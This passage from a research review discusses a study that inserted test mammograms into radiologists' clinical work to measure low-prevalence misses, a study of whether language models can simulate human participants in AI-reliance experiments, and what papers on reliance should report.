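| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed far more cancers in routine work than in the laboratory, although the images were the same. Seven of the 15 cancers that their group had missed in the clinic were found by all six laboratory readers. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but its direction matches the low-prevalence effect seen in the laboratory.

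Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the rarity of cancer, but the clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways. Radiologists in the clinic had other work to do and believed they were reading real patients' images, while those in the laboratory knew they were in a study. The researchers argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, which would make low motivation an unlikely cause of the extra misses. Interruptions and fatigue might still have contributed.

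A cleaner comparison would have used the same share of cancers in the clinic and the laboratory, but this was hardly possible. Raising the share to 50 per cent in the clinic would have alerted the radiologists. Lowering it to 1 per cent in the laboratory would have required 5,000 cases to include 50 cancers. At the pace of the laboratory session, each radiologist would have needed about 150 hours to read them.

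The researchers chose cases to cover a range of difficulty, and included some early mammograms in which the original reader had overlooked the cancer. The 30 per cent figure is therefore also not an estimate of how many cancers the hospital normally missed.

The ethical arrangements took a lot of work. The radiologists gave written consent, and the hospital's review board approved the study. The researchers invented a name, number and medical history for each case, and kept the cases out of official reports. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final report of an abnormality. None reported recognizing a test case before then. Consent may have made them more careful, in which case the clinic's true miss rate for these cancers would be even higher than the study found.

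The images in both phases carried marks from detection software, but Evans and colleagues did not vary the marks. A hospital could adapt the method to study reliance by inserting cancers that its software is known to miss. The method would be much riskier for an aid that acts at once or whose advice people follow immediately. A false cockpit reading could lead a crew to do something dangerous before anyone could tell them it was a test. Live test cases therefore best suit work that consists of separate cases and leaves enough time to catch a mistake before it does harm.

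### Can language models stand in for participants?

A much quicker way to run an experiment is to ask a language model to respond as a participant would. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested this approach in October 2026 by trying to reproduce Rel-A.I., Zhou and colleagues' 50-person experiment. Participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer to a question, which expressed some degree of certainty, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. The questions covered five subjects, including mathematics and law.

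Wang and Hu asked seven openly available models the same questions. They had some models state a choice and measured the probability that the other models gave to each option. Averaging their results over the five subjects gives the following rates of reliance.

| How certain the AI sounded | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Phi 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% | 43% | 35% | 93% |
| Moderate | 54% | 33% | 22% | 93% |
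| Weak | 9% | 11% | under 1% | 77% |

Like people, all three of these models relied more on an AI that sounded sure than on one that sounded unsure, but the size of the effect was far from the human result. Going from weak to strong certainty raised people's reliance by 77 percentage points but Mistral Small's by only 32. The smallest model in the study looked up every answer, however certain the AI sounded.

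The models did worse on differences between subject areas, such as people's slightly greater reliance on the AI for mathematics than for law. Mistral Small, which came closest to people's overall rates, was wrong about these differences by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no difference between subject areas would have produced an error of only 4.6 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a second group of 50 people would have differed from the first by about 3.5 points.

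A high rank correlation can also overstate how closely a model matches people. Across all 15 combinations of subject and certainty, Qwen 72B's rates had a rank correlation of .87 with people's, but a rule that ignored the subject and used one rate for each level of certainty reached .94.

Telling the models to play different kinds of people did not reliably help. It cut the average error between Phi 3.5's overall rates and the human ones from 38 to 20 points, but the model's error on differences between subjects rose from 10 to 17.

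These models were all fairly small or old by late 2026, and Wang and Hu did not test any of the leading ones, which may well do better. They also compared the models with only one human experiment. Its questions had right answers and its choices had no serious consequences, so even a close match would not have shown that a model can imitate a nurse on a night shift. Checking that would require collecting data from nurses, which is what researchers hoped to avoid.

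For now, simulated participants seem most useful for trying out materials, because a model can respond to thousands of versions of a question in minutes. Wang and Hu found no good evidence that these models can even identify which conditions are worth testing on people.

### What a paper should report

Zhou and colleagues, who ran the original experiment, published the questions and the 15 average rates, but not each person's choices or which expression of certainty went with which question. Wang and Hu therefore had to reconstruct the pairings. Depending on their statistical assumptions, between 8 and 14 of the 30 differences between subjects were clear enough to count as real. Individual records would have allowed a much firmer answer.

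Other researchers can reweight a result only if the paper breaks it down. For an experiment on reliance, this means reporting how often people accepted right and wrong advice in each situation, with the number of cases behind each rate. The paper should also report how much people differed, because an average can hide a few who never check. Readers need to know how often the aid failed, whether it failed at random or on the hard cases, and what participants knew about this. They also need the payment rule, the instructions, the feedback and the amount of practice, since each of these can change how much people rely on an aid.

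Researchers should name the job they have in mind and say whether they expect the direction, the ranking or the size of the effect to hold in that job. According to Egami and Hartman, few empirical studies explicitly analyze external validity. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that omitting this analysis leaves a gap in the causal claim itself, because without assumptions about external validity a researcher can't say under what conditions the cause has its effect.

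A hospital can do more with specific results than with a conclusion such as "people rely too much on AI", which gives it no figures to calculate with. An invented example of a specific result is: "Trainee radiologists with two hours' practice accepted 10 per cent of the software's wrong advice under low workload and 40 per cent under high workload. Half the cases contained a tumour, and the software's errors fell at random." A hospital that knows how often its software fails under each workload could weight the two rates accordingly. It could also see that tumours are far rarer among its cases and that its radiologists are more experienced, and treat the resulting estimate with caution.
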